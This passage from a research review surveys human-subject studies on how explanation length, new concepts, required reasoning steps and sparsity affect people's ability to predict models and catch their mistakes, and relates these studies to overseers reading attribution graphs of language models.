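Three players are too few to rule out a small advantage on random boards, and later experiments found one. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), Gobet and Simon reviewed 13 comparisons and found that the strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in all 13 except the original study. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale recalled about five more pieces from real positions but only one more from random ones. Most of the expert's advantage therefore depends on familiar patterns. Gobet and Simon think the rest may arise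 partly because a few familiar patterns appear on random boards by chance.

These experiments tested memory for chess pieces, so they can only suggest how people read features. But if overseers learn in a similar way, an explanation with the same L0 and the same number of items on the screen could be short for one person and long for another. An experienced researcher might recognize the features that produced "DAG" as one familiar pattern, an acronym built from first letters. A newcomer would see a dozen separate features and have to work out how they fit together.

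Researchers who choose an L0 by looking at their own results, as Ameisen and colleagues did, may be comfortable with more features than most overseers could handle, so choosing L0 this way calls for care.

Expertise should also help less when L0 is so low that features mix unrelated concepts, because readers then have fewer familiar patterns to recognise. This could remove much of experts' advantage. Experts may also have to start again when researchers train a new SAE with different features, just as a chess master would if the pieces moved differently.

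Recognising a pattern can also cause mistakes. An expert who has often seen the feature for "starts with S" may assume, without checking, that it is active on "short". If absorption has made the feature inactive there, a novice who reads every label might notice sooner that it is missing.

Learning useful chunks also takes time. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught people to recode groups of binary digits as single numbers, so that 101 became 5. After five to ten minutes of study, everyone could remember more digits, but the improvement was smaller than expected. People probably lost track of the next group while translating the last one. Smith then practised for much longer and could repeat about 40 binary digits.

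Participants in interpretability studies usually have little time to learn the features. If they do badly with a long explanation, an overseer who has used the same features for months might still do well with it. Participants could also do badly with a short explanation if it contains unfamiliar concepts. Experiments on rules with newly defined concepts can measure this effect directly.

### Preferring an explanation and understanding it

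Designers could ask people what length of explanation they like, but people may not prefer the explanations they understand best. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people prefer simple explanations at all. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, asked people to diagnose aliens whose symptoms could come from either one disease or two. People tended to choose the single disease unless the combination of two was considerably more probable.

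In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) found the opposite preference when they asked people to rate real explanations from the internet, many of them from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Simpler explanations did not get better ratings, and people tended to prefer explanations with more causes. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

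These results are compatible because one disease explained all the symptoms in the alien experiment, so a second added nothing, while in an everyday explanation another cause may fill a real gap. Pruning an attribution graph can also leave gaps, so a reader could have a good reason to prefer the longer version. These studies measured which explanations people found better, so they don't show which would help people predict what happens next.

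People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zippers, locks and toilets. The participants then wrote detailed explanations of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because they had noticed how much they couldn't explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was much weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films.

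The illusion was strongest for devices with visible parts, perhaps because people mistake what they can see for something they know. A diagram of features also shows the parts of a mechanism, so it could encourage the same mistake. Leaving some parts out might make the mistake worse if the remaining ones look like a complete account.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) later found a similar effect with explanations of an AI system. They showed people without technical training how much each input had added to or subtracted from individual predictions. People's ratings of their own understanding fell once the researchers tested it. The explanations were additive, so people could read each contribution separately, but they still overestimated how well they understood the whole system.

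People in the experiment by Halford and colleagues were less easily misled. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* reports that their confidence fell along with their accuracy as the interactions became more complex, probably because they had to answer every problem before rating their confidence. Overseers who read an explanation and then approve or reject an output may never get this warning that they don't understand the model. Asking them to predict what the model will do on a new input, before they say whether they understand it, would give them that warning.

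## How the length and content of rules affect readers

Research on memory can suggest why long explanations are hard to follow, but not how much each added item slows a reader down. To measure this, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length and content of explanations and timed people as they used them. The explanations were decision sets (lists of independent if-then rules), not neural-network features, but the experiments changed one property of the explanation at a time, which studies of features have rarely done.

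### Rules about imaginary aliens

Each question was about a different alien, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge or earlier answers. In the recipe domain, the rules linked the alien's situation to groups of food it liked. In the clinical domain, they linked symptoms to types of drug. A short rule set for recipes might look like this:

| If the alien's situation is | It will be satisfied with |
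|---|---|
| calm, or both nodding and sunny | spices, or vegetables together with grains |
| calm, or both rainy and grumpy | dairy, or vegetables |

Suppose the alien is nodding and grumpy on a sunny day. The first rule applies, because "nodding" and "sunny" are both true. The second doesn't, because it isn't raining and the alien isn't calm. People had to do one of three tasks with a case like this:

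- Predict what to recommend. Spices would be correct, and so would vegetables with grains.
- Verify a suggested meal. Rice and ginger would satisfy the alien, because ginger is a spice. (A list on the screen showed which foods belonged to which group.)
- Judge whether a change to the situation would change the verdict on the meal. If "sunny" became "rainy", the second rule would apply instead of the first. Rice and ginger would then fail, because the meal has no dairy or vegetables.

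Lage and colleagues ran six online experiments with 150 people each. They analysed responses from 367 of these 900 people, excluding everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question. The results therefore describe people who could already handle this kind of logic.

### What slowed people down

In each domain, one experiment varied the size of the rule set from 2 to 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms on the right-hand side of each rule. Another varied the number of newly defined concepts from 1 to 5. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by the same group, gives an example in which one line defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and later lines use the word. Half of the rule sets defined each concept on its own line like this, and the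 other half repeated the full phrase in every rule that needed it. The third experiment varied how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules.

The table shows how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rule set | Clinical | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s (not significant) |
| One more term on the right-hand side | +2.4 s | +1.6 s (not significant) |
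| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts left inside the rules instead of defined separately | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of each fact | +1.9 s (not significant) | +0.9 s (not significant) |

Lengthening the rules from 2 lines to 10 slowed readers by 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five slowed them by about 24 seconds. In both domains, adding one new concept slowed readers about as much as adding five or six lines.

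Lage and colleagues write that length had a significant effect only in the recipe domain, but their table shows a significant effect only in the clinical domain. The figures here follow the table. The conference version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), has the same mismatch. The prose and the table also disagree in this way about three other results, so either the prose or the table probably has the two domains swapped. The mismatch makes little difference to the conclusions, because the effects have similar sizes in both domains.

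No type of complexity significantly changed accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why people responded to difficulty by taking more time. In pilot studies, people were much less accurate when they had a time limit, so complex rules might lead an overseer with a deadline to make mistakes.

Judging a change took people 9 to 21 seconds longer than predicting a recommendation, depending on the experiment. The largest difference equals the estimated effect of 18 more lines. People were also significantly less accurate at judging changes in five of the six experiments, even though they could get half of those questions right by guessing. Overseers often need to know what a model would have done in a slightly different case, so an explanation that works well for prediction may still be too hard to use for this.

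### Displayed items and required steps

The experiments didn't compare new concepts and length on equal terms, so the results don't establish that new concepts burden readers about five times as much as length. People had to use every new concept to reach the answer, but they could scan the left-hand sides of the rules for the one that applied and ignore the rest. In the size experiments, each fact about the alien appeared three times whether the rule set had 2 lines or 10, so longer rule sets mostly contained more irrelevant text. The number of steps a reader has to take may therefore matter more than the number of items on the screen.

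The comparison between the two ways of presenting concepts supports this reading. People were 13 and 8 seconds slower with separate definitions, although Lage and colleagues had expected them to be faster because these definitions break a long rule into simpler pieces. The rule sets had three concepts on average, so separate definitions made them three lines longer, which should add only 3 or 4 seconds at the rates in the table. People may have spent the rest of the time finding a definition, working out whether it applied, and returning to the rule that used it. An earlier study by Narayanan and colleagues, which used only the verification task, found a similar preference for one long line.

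Repeating a fact in more rules should have slowed people down, because they had more rules to check. The estimates suggest that it did, but they are too imprecise to be sure. In the clinical domain, each repetition could plausibly have had any effect from a slight speed-up to a delay of about 5 seconds.

The concepts were also unusually hard to learn. Coughing has no obvious connection to "windy", and every question came with new definitions, so nobody could learn to treat a concept as a single familiar unit. Lage and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. Readers might therefore need much less than 6 extra seconds for a label such as "starts with S", especially after some practice. An unfamiliar feature with a vague label could be more like the concepts in these experiments.

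A better test would keep the display fixed and vary only the number of steps. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) came close to this. A classification tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which gives the final classification. In a tree for animals, the first question might be whether the animal gives milk. If it does, the reader can immediately classify it as a mammal, but the reader might have to answer five more questions to identify an insect.

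Piltaver and colleagues tested 69 data-mining experts, students and other computing specialists. They varied the number of leaves in a tree from 3 to 11, and the depth of the deepest leaf that people needed to answer the question. When people classified animals, greater depth significantly slowed them down in 13 of 18 comparisons between questions about trees of the same size and shape. More leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question wasn't trivial, and the evidence for this effect was generally weaker. The gap between the two effects narrowed on tasks that required people to study more of the tree, as one would expect if the number of required steps is what matters.

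However, when participants rated how comprehensible 11 whole trees were, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. These ratings may be reasonable, because someone with no particular question in mind may have to consider the whole tree. But a designer who asks people to rate a diagram will mostly learn about its size, even if its users will later care about only one path through it.

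Showing a tree as a diagram instead of plain text improved people's ratings more than cutting it from 10 leaves to 4. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant no difference, people preferred the diagram by 2.3 points and the smaller tree by 1.9. They also preferred meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.5 points. People were slower and less accurate at checking negated statements, and negation had a larger effect than depth or the number of leaves. An explanation that depends on a feature being inactive may therefore be harder to use than one of the same length that depends only on active features.

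Experience made the most difference on the hardest task, finding an unusual property of a group, such as birds that can't fly. Experts answered 89% of these questions correctly and students 64%. On simple classification, both groups were nearly always right. An overseer's work is more like finding something unexpected than simple classification, so a study that gives experts simple prediction tasks could make a diagram look easier to use than it would be in practice.

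### Counting the steps

If steps matter more than items, designers need a way to count steps. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. In a decision tree, each branching point takes three operations and the leaf takes two. In their example, an input that passes through 5 branching points takes 17 operations and one that passes through 10 takes 32, although the reader sees the same tree both times.

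In one study, people worked out the output of a model by hand, then said what the output would be after a small change to the input. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression (which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results) and a small neural network. For the question about the change, people could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The analysis covered 930 people, and guessing would have been right half the time.

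| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% |

People took longer on inputs that needed more operations, and some spent over 30 minutes on the neural network. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that the other two models covered too narrow a range to show a trend, or that some people never understood the task. The decision tree plot combined inputs from four trees of different sizes, so larger trees, rather than longer paths, could explain part of the decline. The results fit the idea that required steps matter, but they separate steps from items less well than the experiment with animals did.

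In the logistic regression, every weight contributes to the answer, so each item on the screen is also a required step, and removing one always saves work. An explanation that adds up the effects of independent features is similar. But in an attribution graph, the number of steps depends on the question. To see why the model began its acronym with D, a reader can follow one chain from "Digital" to the output. To predict what would happen without the "Digital" features, the reader may have to follow every path that leads out of them. The graph has the same number of nodes in both cases, so neither the node count nor L0 measures how much work the reader has to do.

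A single count may also not suit every dataset. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) trained 500 decision trees on each dataset, all above a set level of accuracy, and timed people as they predicted one tree's output. An algorithm then used the times to pick the next tree to test, searching for one whose output people could predict quickly. After ten rounds on data about mushrooms, the search reached a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths. On census data, it reached a tree that used the fewest different features.

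The mushroom result can't separate the effects of displayed items and required steps, because the chosen tree had few of both. The census result might reflect lookup time, since people saw a list of only the features the tree used, and fewer features meant a shorter list to search. But only seven to nine people tested each tree, and the differences in speed weren't statistically significant. The study is better evidence that the best tree by one count could rank far down the list by another, so a designer who chose the wrong count could reject the tree that people would find easiest.

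*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a way to narrow the options before testing them on people. A program stands in for the reader and learns to make decisions from the explanations. In one validation study, this program was a decision tree with at most two levels, because the researchers assumed people would struggle to learn deeper logic in one session. Limiting the number of required steps seems more sensible than limiting length alone. But the two-level limit was an assumption, so success with the program can't show that it is the right limit for people.

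### Why people sometimes prefer longer rules

Some studies suggest that longer explanations aren't always harder to use. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, describe a 2011 experiment in which Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked students to compare pairs of models. The students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was labour, which they were expected to know about, but smaller ones easier when it was contact lenses. In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, medical experts rejected rules as too short and preferred explanations that showed a weight for every attribute.

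Both studies recorded people's opinions, not how well they could use the models. Fürnkranz and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when applying it and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A long rule could easily be more plausible but less comprehensible than a short one. Familiarity with the subject may also affect both, because people who have it can check each added condition against what they know, while newcomers just have more to read.

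Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. Each of the 158 pairs had a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. For example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell, and another by its gills, stalk, ring and spores. The table shows how strongly people favoured the longer rule, on a scale where 0 means length made no difference.

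| Subject | Pairs | Correlation between length and preference (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Films | 32 | −0.01 (not significant) |

Part of this preference may come from misreading the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. A person who reads a rule this way may think that each added condition makes it cover more cases, when it can only cover fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test for mushrooms and cities with new participants, and excluded those who failed questions about the meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (correlation −0.03) but only weakened for mushrooms (0.28). With just ten pairs, the mushroom result could depend on a few particular rules.

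The longer rules were about as reliable as the shorter ones, so people who found them more convincing did not have better grounds. The remaining preference for longer rules could still reflect a reasonable wish for more evidence, since someone has to decide whether to eat the mushroom, and four signs that it is safe may seem more convincing than one. An overseer could also mistake a diagram that lists many features supporting the model's answer for stronger evidence.

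People can also overlook how much evidence supports a rule. In another test with the film rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules, along with how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule was right about 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and a longer one about 29 of 55, or 53%. The first percentage is much more reliable because it comes from far more films. Across all the pairs, people tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage, but the number of films had no significant effect on their choice. Similarly, an overseer could trust a feature description that fits 9 of 10 examples as much as one that fits 900 of 1,000.

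## Whether showing fewer inputs helps people predict a model or catch its mistakes

The experiments on rule sets mostly tested whether people could apply an explanation correctly. But someone can work out exactly what a model will do without noticing that it is wrong, because catching a mistake also requires comparing the model's answer with what they know about the world. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. A model with fewer inputs was much easier to predict when people could see how it worked, but there was no clear sign that it helped them catch mistakes.

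### Two inputs or eight

People estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. One version of the model used all eight, and the other used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people saw the model's weights, while others saw only its price. The two versions' prices, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for all but one apartment.

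The two-input model was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 people, about 250 for each of the four combinations of input count and visibility, and another 250 with no model. After ten practice apartments, people with a model guessed what price it would give for a new apartment, saw the price it gave, and then estimated the sale price themselves. They were much better at predicting the visible two-input model than the other three (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high had the same result (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001).

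The published test statistics make it possible to separate the effect of input count from the effect of visibility. The table shows how much each change affected people's error in predicting the model, in standard deviations. A negative number means the change reduced the error.

| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| From eight inputs to two, weights visible | −1.10 | −1.25 |
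| From eight inputs to two, weights hidden | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| From hidden weights to visible, two inputs | −0.63 | −0.76 |
| From hidden weights to visible, eight inputs | +0.18 | +0.31 |

Having fewer inputs helped people predict the model a great deal when they could see its weights. It helped much less when they couldn't, and in the second experiment that smaller benefit could be due to chance. Seeing the weights helped when there were two inputs, but people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model, even compared with those who had only the practice examples.

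This is strong evidence that people find a short formula easier to simulate than a long one. It doesn't show where the difficulty begins, because the experiments tested no formulas with three to seven inputs.

Predicting the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than people were, so they would have done better on average by copying its price. In all three experiments that compared the two, people did not stay significantly closer to the visible two-input model than to the hidden eight-input one (p = 0.50, 0.63 and 0.38), though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to. The number of inputs by itself made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model either. In the first experiment, people did say they were more confident in the visible two-input model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

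### Predicting a mistake without catching it

In the first two experiments, the last two apartments exposed a flaw in the model, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom no matter how few bedrooms there are. The researchers made up one of these apartments, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so it had no true price. The two-input formula gives $1,516,000 for it, and both versions of the model showed people a price of $1.5 million. The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two versions predicted about $1.2 million and $1.1 million.

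On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's price than people who didn't (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The published variances imply a difference of about $37,000, or 2.5% of the model's price. The second experiment found the same effect (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001), with a difference of about $6,700, or 4.5%. The harm was therefore fairly small. On the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how close people stayed to the model's price.

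In the first experiment, people who saw the weights also made estimates that differed slightly more from the model's on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). They relied on the model a little less when it was fairly accurate and a little more when it was badly wrong, which is the opposite of what an overseer should do.

The effect of input count on catching this mistake is less clear. It was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.29), but it was in the second (p = 0.045) and third (p = 0.001). In the third, it was about $43,000, slightly more than the effect of visibility in the first. The tables of test results don't show whether two inputs were better or worse than eight. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of input count and left the eight-input model out of the last experiment, but these results suggest that the effect was worth testing further.

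The researchers considered two explanations for the harm from showing the weights. People might have been too focused on the weights to notice that the apartment was odd. Or they might have been influenced by their guesses of the model's price, which stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. People who could predict the model well would have guessed much too high.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned there was a model. They then saw the model's price next to their own estimate and could revise it. This time, seeing the weights did no detectable harm (p = 0.85 for the three-bathroom apartment). Making an estimate first may have led people to look more carefully at each apartment, but this experiment also had a shorter practice phase, which may have contributed to the result.

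The fourth experiment had 800 people and used only the two-input model. Nobody had to guess the model's price, which removed that possible source of bias, but people who saw the weights still corrected the mistakes less (t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51 on two odd apartments, both p < 0.001). Half the participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the weights made no significant difference on the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.996) or on an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = 0.10).

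Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. The message supports the idea that people were overlooking something, but it would be surprising if two weights and a constant were enough to overload them. If so little information can distract people from an odd case, cutting an explanation to a handful of features won't necessarily prevent this.

The message worked partly because it told people where to look. An overseer would need a similar warning for problems nobody has identified yet. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to flag unusual inputs. This could help with unusual apartments, but not with a mistake on an input that looks normal.

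Someone can correctly calculate the model's prediction of $1,516,000 and still miss the mistake if they don't know that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom home. The researchers used the weights to design the odd apartments, so the weights did help people who were looking for flaws. Participants were asked to estimate prices instead. An overseer whose task is to find flaws might get more from a short explanation than they did. The results come from a single flaw and only a few odd apartments, so they can't show how often people would miss other kinds of mistakes.

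### Choosing the better of two models

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested many more lengths. They showed 796 people bar charts for pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings. Each chart showed the most important inputs to one model, in 1 to 19 bars. People chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. One model in each pair was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The new listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the correct choice.

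The number of bars had no detectable effect (estimated log-odds coefficient 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). But if the coefficient is per added bar, the interval doesn't rule out a large effect. Someone who was right half the time with one bar could be right anywhere from 37% to 75% of the time with 19 bars.

People also did badly overall. The table shows how often they chose correctly for each source of bars. Ridge and lasso are two kinds of linear model, and SHAP is a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. As a control, some people saw bars with random lengths. "Sparse" here refers to data with extra inputs, many of them yes/no categories, not to the number of bars.

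| Source of the bars | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People who saw random bars, which contain no information, were still right 60% of the time on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suggest that they chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions warned against relying on this. That strategy would be right on six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones. The baseline for the sparse data is therefore about 60%, and both linear models scored below it.

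Some of the choices may have been nearly impossible because the two models were almost equally accurate. On the dense data, the two ridge models had accuracy scores of 0.448 and 0.440 on the new listings. People did best with SHAP on the sparse data, where the gap was largest (0.648 against 0.286). A larger gap didn't always help, since people scored below 50% with ridge on the sparse data despite a gap of 0.14. But a task that people can barely do with any explanation is a poor way to find out which explanation length is best.

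Choosing between models is also a different task from predicting a model's output, so the null result is compatible with the finding that people are much better at predicting the output of a two-input formula than of an eight-input one.

### When the model itself is sparse

A short explanation of a complicated model has to leave things out. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) simplified part of the model while keeping the explanation the same length.

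The last layer of an image classifier scores each class by adding up weighted neurons. In a standard ResNet-50, every class uses all 2,048 neurons. Wong and colleagues replaced this layer with one that used only 20 to 30 neurons per class. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

They then tested whether people could predict how each version would score images. Each person saw five of the neurons that a version used for a class, with their weights and images that showed what activated each neuron, but wasn't told what the class was. They chose which of three photographs fitted the class best, and their answer counted as correct if the model also gave that photograph the highest score. People were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

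The length of the explanation can't account for this gap, since everyone saw five neurons. But seeing five neurons tells people a good deal about a decision based on 20 or 30, and may tell them very little about one based on 2,048. When Wong and colleagues limited each class to its ten most heavily weighted neurons, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5% for the dense layer but only from 72.2% to 69.8% for the sparse one. The neurons the sparse layer used may also have been clearer, since in a separate test people identified what a neuron responded to in 20% more cases with the sparse layer.

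Two pruned attribution graphs could have the same number of nodes, but one might show most of what produced the output and the other only a small part of it. The experiment suggests that people would predict the model much better with the more complete graph, though it tested only the last layer of an image classifier.

Wong and colleagues also found that they could correct more than 30% of the sparse version's mistakes by switching off one neuron per image. They showed people misclassified images together with a picture of what activated the top neuron for the wrong class. People said the pattern was present in 70.7% of the images, compared with 16.6% when the researchers substituted a random neuron. So people could often see what had caused the mistake. But this doesn't show that sparsity helps people catch mistakes, because the researchers had already found both the mistake and the neuron,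 and they didn't run the test with the dense layer.

A sparse last layer helped Wong and colleagues find a mistake in a model that detects toxic comments. An earlier version of the model had treated mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity, and other researchers had retrained it to remove this bias. Wong and colleagues gave the retrained model a sparse last layer and looked at which words activated its neurons. They found that it now treated the same kinds of words as evidence that a comment was not toxic. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the model's classification to non-toxic 74.4% of the time.

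The retrained model with its original dense layer had the same flaw, and the word changed its verdict 62.2% of the time, but the flaw was harder to see from that model's neurons. The sparse version helped people find a serious mistake that was also in the original. This is only one case, though, and those people were researchers looking for a mistake.

### How many concepts people can check

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the number of items on the screen. They explained a scene classifier by giving each visible concept a weight. For example, a bed might add 4.2 to the score for "bedroom", and a coffee table might subtract 1.5.

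In the study, 125 people saw either 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images for each scene. Those shown concepts marked which ones they could see in a photograph. The page then added up the weights and showed a score for each of four scenes. People chose the scene they thought the model had picked, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct scene |
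|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People given more concepts took longer overall and missed a larger share of the concepts that were present. They also spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds when there were 8 and 1.4 seconds when there were 32. Yet their accuracy at identifying the scene hardly changed.

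For the concept explanations, however, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the last column from the concepts each person had marked, taking the scene with the highest score. People never had to combine 32 weights themselves, so the column doesn't measure how well they reasoned. A longer list may also make each missed concept less important, which would offset the poorer recognition. With only about 30 people per group and results that varied widely from person to person, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

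Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, based on the decline in recognition and on what people said they preferred. When people could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. They chose after seeing how often each length correctly explained the model's output, and some picked 32 because it was more accurate. Nobody used 64 concepts in the recognition task, so 32 is a reasonable guideline for how much people are willing to read, but the study doesn't show that it is the most they can understand.

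The number of items also doesn't measure how hard each one is to read. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) uses explanations with a separate line chart for each input. The chart for floor area, for example, might show the price rising quickly and then levelling off. A straight line is easier to read than a curve with several bends, so two explanations with the same inputs can take very different amounts of effort to read.

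COGAM estimates the effort of reading its charts from the number of visual chunks in them. It then smooths some curves and replaces others with a single weight, which can reduce the effort without dropping inputs. *Incremental XAI* (2024) points out that the more common approach, showing fewer inputs, limits what an explanation can express.

*Human-centred explainable AI*, an article from NUS Computing at the National University of Singapore, reports that the researchers calibrated their chunk estimates against reading times and then ran a user study. They tested how easily people could read the explanations and how well they remembered them and applied them to new cases. Simple linear models with few inputs took the least effort, COGAM took more, and the full curves took the most. The linear models were also the least accurate. This suggests that a designer could sometimes make a feature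 diagram easier to understand by simplifying its labels or connections, without changing the number of features.

### Which tasks need a short explanation

People can learn something useful about a model and still be unable to predict it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to guess whether a linear model would call a hotel review genuine or fake, and then to edit the review to make the model less confident in its answer. During practice, but not during the test, some participants saw highlights showing how much each word counted.

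People who had practised with the highlights guessed the model's answer correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who hadn't, so both groups were close to chance. But the practised group's edits lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the other group. Measuring only prediction would have missed this difference. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn what a few words do without understanding how all the words combine. The experiment didn't vary the number of highlights, so it can't show whether fewer would have worked better.

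*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* tested more directly whether different tasks need different explanations. Each explanation gave a weight to every trait of an imaginary alien. "Faithful" explanations matched the model as closely as possible near the case being explained. "Sparse" ones set most weights to zero, "robust" ones gave similar cases similar weights, and a fourth kind did both. The researchers first ran the tasks with a simple program in place of a reader, then checked the program's predictions with 156 people.

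| Task | Best for the program | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a doctor used a forbidden trait | Faithful | Confirmed |
| Decide whether a change raises or lowers a risk score | Robust | Significantly better than sparse, but not than the other two |
| Predict a diagnosis | Faithful and sparse about equal | Partly confirmed |
| Predict a diagnosis with little mental effort to spare | Sparse | Mixed |

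Sparse explanations did worse on the forbidden trait because they left out small weights. If a doctor gave the trait a weight of only 0.05, a faithful explanation would show it and a sparse one would set it to zero. One participant noticed that the explanation gave the trait zero weight even in practice cases where the doctor had used it, and wasn't sure whether to trust the explanation. A pruned diagram creates the same problem for an overseer who needs to know whether a model used someone's race or religion, because even a small influence may be unacceptable.

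To judge the effect of a change, people needed to know the general trend. The model's risk score rose and fell repeatedly with small changes in the inputs, and the faithful explanation described the slope at one point. That slope could be right there and still give the wrong direction for a larger change. The robust explanation ignored these fluctuations and gave the overall direction. The useful simplification here was to describe many cases in the same way, which doesn't require a shorter list of inputs.

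The argument for sparse explanations was that people can put in only limited mental effort. When the program could use only the two largest weights to work out a diagnosis, it did best with explanations that had few weights to begin with. The researchers tried to impose the same limit on people with a timer. They write that people then did better with sparse explanations than with faithful ones (p < 0.01), but their table shows no significant difference among all participants. They had also chosen a model that a short explanation could describe accurately, so people lost little by seeing fewer weights.

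Of the 17 differences that the program predicted, seven held for all participants and 13 held for the better-performing half. Each combination of task and explanation had only about ten people, so the better half was about five. Selecting people by score also removes those whom the explanation failed to help, and an overseer may well be someone it would not help. The result for the forbidden trait is the most convincing because it held for all participants and there is a simple reason for it.

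## Which properties of a circuit predict whether an overseer understands it

The explanations in those experiments were short enough to show in full. Explanations of a language model's answers are usually too long for that, so researchers shorten them, and readers depend on what the researchers kept. In the best-known example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at "Austin" when given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

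### From thousands of features to a handful of boxes

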